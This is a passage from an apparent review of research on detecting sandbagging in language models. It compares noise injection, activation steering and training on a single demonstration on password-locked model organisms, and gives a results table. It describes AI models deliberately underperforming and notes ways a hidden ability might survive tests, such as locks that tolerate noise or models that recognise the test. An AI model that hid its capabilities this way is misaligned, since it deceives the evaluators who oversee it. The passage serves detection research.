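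Taylor and colleagues also compared each ratio with how far the trained model had fallen below the original Llama on the same task. The correlation was 0.74, and the trend was similar with and without the password. They conclude that noise detects performance below a model's potential, whatever the cause. Part of the correlation may arise because a lower score leaves more room for both real and chance improvement. They ran the noise test only on Cedar, Oak and their unlocked versions, so they did not compare these with a model that was simply weak.

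Their appendix counts a rise on tic-tac-toe as a success because Oak "sandbags" there. Elsewhere, the paper says Oak sandbags only on Intercode CTF, which would make the same rise a false alarm. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, as published at NeurIPS in 2025, that the response to noise is a "reliable, model-agnostic signal" of sandbagging.

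### When the score does not rise

If the score stays level or falls, this shows only that the noise the experimenter tried did not raise it. With the rough error rates above, an auditor who put the probability of sandbagging at 20% would lower it to about 14% after a negative result on one task, and raise it only to about 30% after a positive one. The evidence is stronger if an instruction in the prompt causes the sandbagging, but an auditor rarely knows in advance whether it does.

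Noise might fail to reveal a concealed ability that a more precise intervention can restore. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) looked for the direction in a model's internal state that best separates honest answers from sandbagged ones. At a single layer, they then reset the state along that direction to its honest value. This restored performance in 28 of 33 runs with models that sandbagged because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Random noise in a state of 4,096 numbers puts only about 1/64 of its length along any one direction, so it may have to severely disturb the rest of the state before it moves the state along the direction that matters.

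A fourth locking method, called circuit breaking, changes the model's internal state across many layers. Resetting one direction failed to unlock the ability at any layer, but the ability was intact, and Tan and colleagues could restore it by inserting the stored attention data that the password normally produces. They didn't test noise on these models, but a lock spread over many layers may well be hard to disturb with random changes.

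A developer could also make the lock tolerant of noise. An early objection in the discussion of *An update on Sandbagging Detection through Model Degradation* was that training for robustness or for energy-efficient hardware might remove the effect. The language models of McCourt and colleagues learned to tolerate faulty arithmetic, and a habit of underperforming might survive noise in the same way. *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations* also raises the possibility that a model could notice the test, though a model that recognises noise wouldn't necessarily change its behaviour.

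If the result is negative, an auditor who can train the model can use a stronger method. Taylor and colleagues trained each model on one correct demonstration of a task, then measured its accuracy on the rest of the test.

| Model and task | Sandbagging | Before | With password | After training on one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard | yes | 75% | 90% | 92% |
| Cedar, Intercode CTF | yes | 31% | 58% | 59% |
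| Oak, Intercode CTF | yes | 28% | 41% | 64% |
| Baobab, tic-tac-toe | no | 28% | none | 98% |
| Maple, tic-tac-toe | no | 5% | none | 59% |

This method recovered the concealed ability in every case of sandbagging, but the honest models Baobab and Maple also improved greatly. It is therefore better at measuring what a model can do than at showing that the model was deliberately underperforming. It also needs a correct demonstration of the task being tested. Training Oak on a BIG-Bench Hard question did not improve its score on the hacking challenges.
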